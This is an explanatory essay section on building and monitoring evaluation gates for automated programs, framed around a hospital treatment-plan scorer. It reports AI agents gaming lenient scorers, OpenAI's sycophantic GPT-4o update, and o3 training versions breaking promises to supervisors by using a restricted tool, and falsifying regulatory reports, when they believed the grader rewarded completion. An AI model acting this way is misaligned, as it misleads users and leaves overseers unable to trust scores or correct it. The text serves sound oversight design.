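Even a scorer built for a different purpose can fail on the plans that matter. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that design aircraft wings. A learned model estimates a wing's performance in about a second, while a full simulation takes about 30 processor-hours. The learned model was trained only on simulations that had worked, and it often predicts strong performance for wings that the simulator can't handle. Of 6,629 requests for a full simulation, 4,009 returned no score.

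Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which simulations would fail. On designs like those in the training data, these ranked a random pair of one failing and one working design correctly 65% to 71% of the time. On designs that the search programs proposed, the range was 41% to 75%, where 50% is chance. A hospital should therefore test a second scorer on the program's own high-scoring plans, not on ordinary past treatments. (A failed simulation doesn't prove that a wing would fly badly, only that the simulator could not confirm the prediction.)

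A second measure also becomes part of the target once the program learns from its results. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an AI research agent that sees one score while it works. On tasks with hidden data, it never sees the score that counts. The agent can't edit the gate, and a proposed change to its tools or instructions must not noticeably lower its results on either visible or hidden tasks. If a change raises the score by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gate holds it for a person to review. A hospital could likewise hold for review any plan that beats the human baseline by an unusually large margin, since such plans are more likely than most to be errors.

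Agents still gamed lenient scorers four times, usually on the first attempt. In another run, an agent wrote a score with its direction reversed, and none of the checks caught it, including known test cases, an adversarial review and an independent check of the result. These results come from one person's system over a few days, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures occur, but they are a good reason to have a person read the score's definition.

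### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update had passed on several measures but was worse than the version it replaced. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The pre-launch tests generally looked good, and users who tried the new version in a small randomized test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. No launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague concerns and released the new version.

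The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

Part of the problem was that training and testing used overlapping measures. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The randomized test also relied on users' ratings, along with their preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it. Randomization made the comparison between the two versions fair, but it couldn't correct for the test's bias toward models that please users.

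OpenAI also found that the changes in the update had each looked beneficial on their own but may have caused the problem in combination. A gate that approves changes one at a time can miss such a problem, so a hospital should test the complete system before each release.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its launch tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a new model first. It also committed to blocking a launch over behavioural concerns even when the figures look good. This last change is the most important for a gate, but it could also block good updates, because testers probably have vague concerns about some of those too. OpenAI's account doesn't estimate how often that would happen. A hospital could record every such concern and later check how often it was justified.

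### Models that respond to the grader

A program can exploit a score without representing it, as the early-discharge example shows. Some language models, however, act on what they believe the grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, measures this behaviour.

Two copies of the same model were trained on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies were then given a task they could not finish without a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

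| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 points to 78. The versions came from OpenAI's training of its o3 model and had received no safety training, so these rates don't describe a released product. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar pattern in a second test, which involved falsifying regulatory reports.

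Training a model to cheat on tests had a related effect. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, it increased how much beliefs about the grader's preferred coding style shifted behaviour, from an average of 33 points to 86.

So a good score may show only that the model detected what the gate rewards. A model optimizing for its developers' goals and one optimizing for a high score will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing, but they may differ when nobody is grading or the grader is wrong. If the hospital's program is a language model trained on the gate's verdicts, the hospital should make its audit cases look like ordinary ones and choose them after the program has written its plans.

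### Monitoring and withdrawal

After launch, the hospital can measure whether the gate still helps by using the doctor's plan in a random share of cases. It should choose these cases from those where the program's plan has passed the gate, because the other patients get the doctor's plan anyway. In the chosen cases, the doctor never sees the program's plan. This is acceptable only where both plans would be reasonable care.

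Suppose 1,000 plans pass each month, the hospital keeps 10% of those patients on the doctor's plan, and about 70% of patients recover. The standard error of the estimated difference in recovery is 4.8 percentage points after one month, which is too large to be much use, and 1.4 points after a year. The hospital can also use the data from these patients, which include recent human decisions with known probabilities, to retrain a deferral rule or evaluate a new policy.

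The hospital can use PACE's betting game in reverse to decide when to stop releasing plans. It pairs each patient kept on the doctor's plan with one who received a released plan, ignores pairs with the same outcome, and bets that the doctor's patient is the one who recovered. If released plans are at least as good as the doctors', the hospital's wealth in the game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the hospital can check after every pair.

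Suppose the released plans deteriorate until only 60% of patients recover on them, compared with 70% on the doctors' plans. The doctor's patient then wins about 61% of the informative pairs. A bet of one half would usually fail to detect this, because 61% is below its break-even point. A bet of 0.2 would take about 130 informative pairs, which requires roughly 280 patients on the doctor's plan. At 100 such patients a month, that takes almost three months, plus 90 days to observe each outcome. If half of the hospital's patients stayed on the doctor's plan, it could collect enough pairs in under three weeks, so it makes sense to start with a large share of patients on that plan and reduce it later.

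Because outcomes arrive so late, the hospital also needs faster warnings. It could repeat the audit of the highest scores and have specialists judge a random sample of releases each month. Before launch, it should write down what would make it withdraw the gate or limit its use:

- The betting test reaches a wealth of 20.
- Specialists find more bad releases than the tolerance allows.
- Scores keep rising on the cases the program learns from but not on hidden ones, a warning sign that Wahi's system also tracks.
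- A planted bad plan passes, or a released plan breaks a fixed rule.
- Several doctors independently report the same concern, even if no measure confirms it.

If a planted plan passes, the hospital should stop all releases immediately, because this shows that the score itself has failed. For an unconfirmed concern, the hospital could put half of the patients back on the doctor's plan while it investigates. Someone must also have the authority to withdraw the gate without the vendor's agreement. OpenAI could restore its previous model within about a day because it still had a working copy. The hospital's equivalent is doctors who still write their own plans, and keeping some patients on those plans helps maintain that skill.
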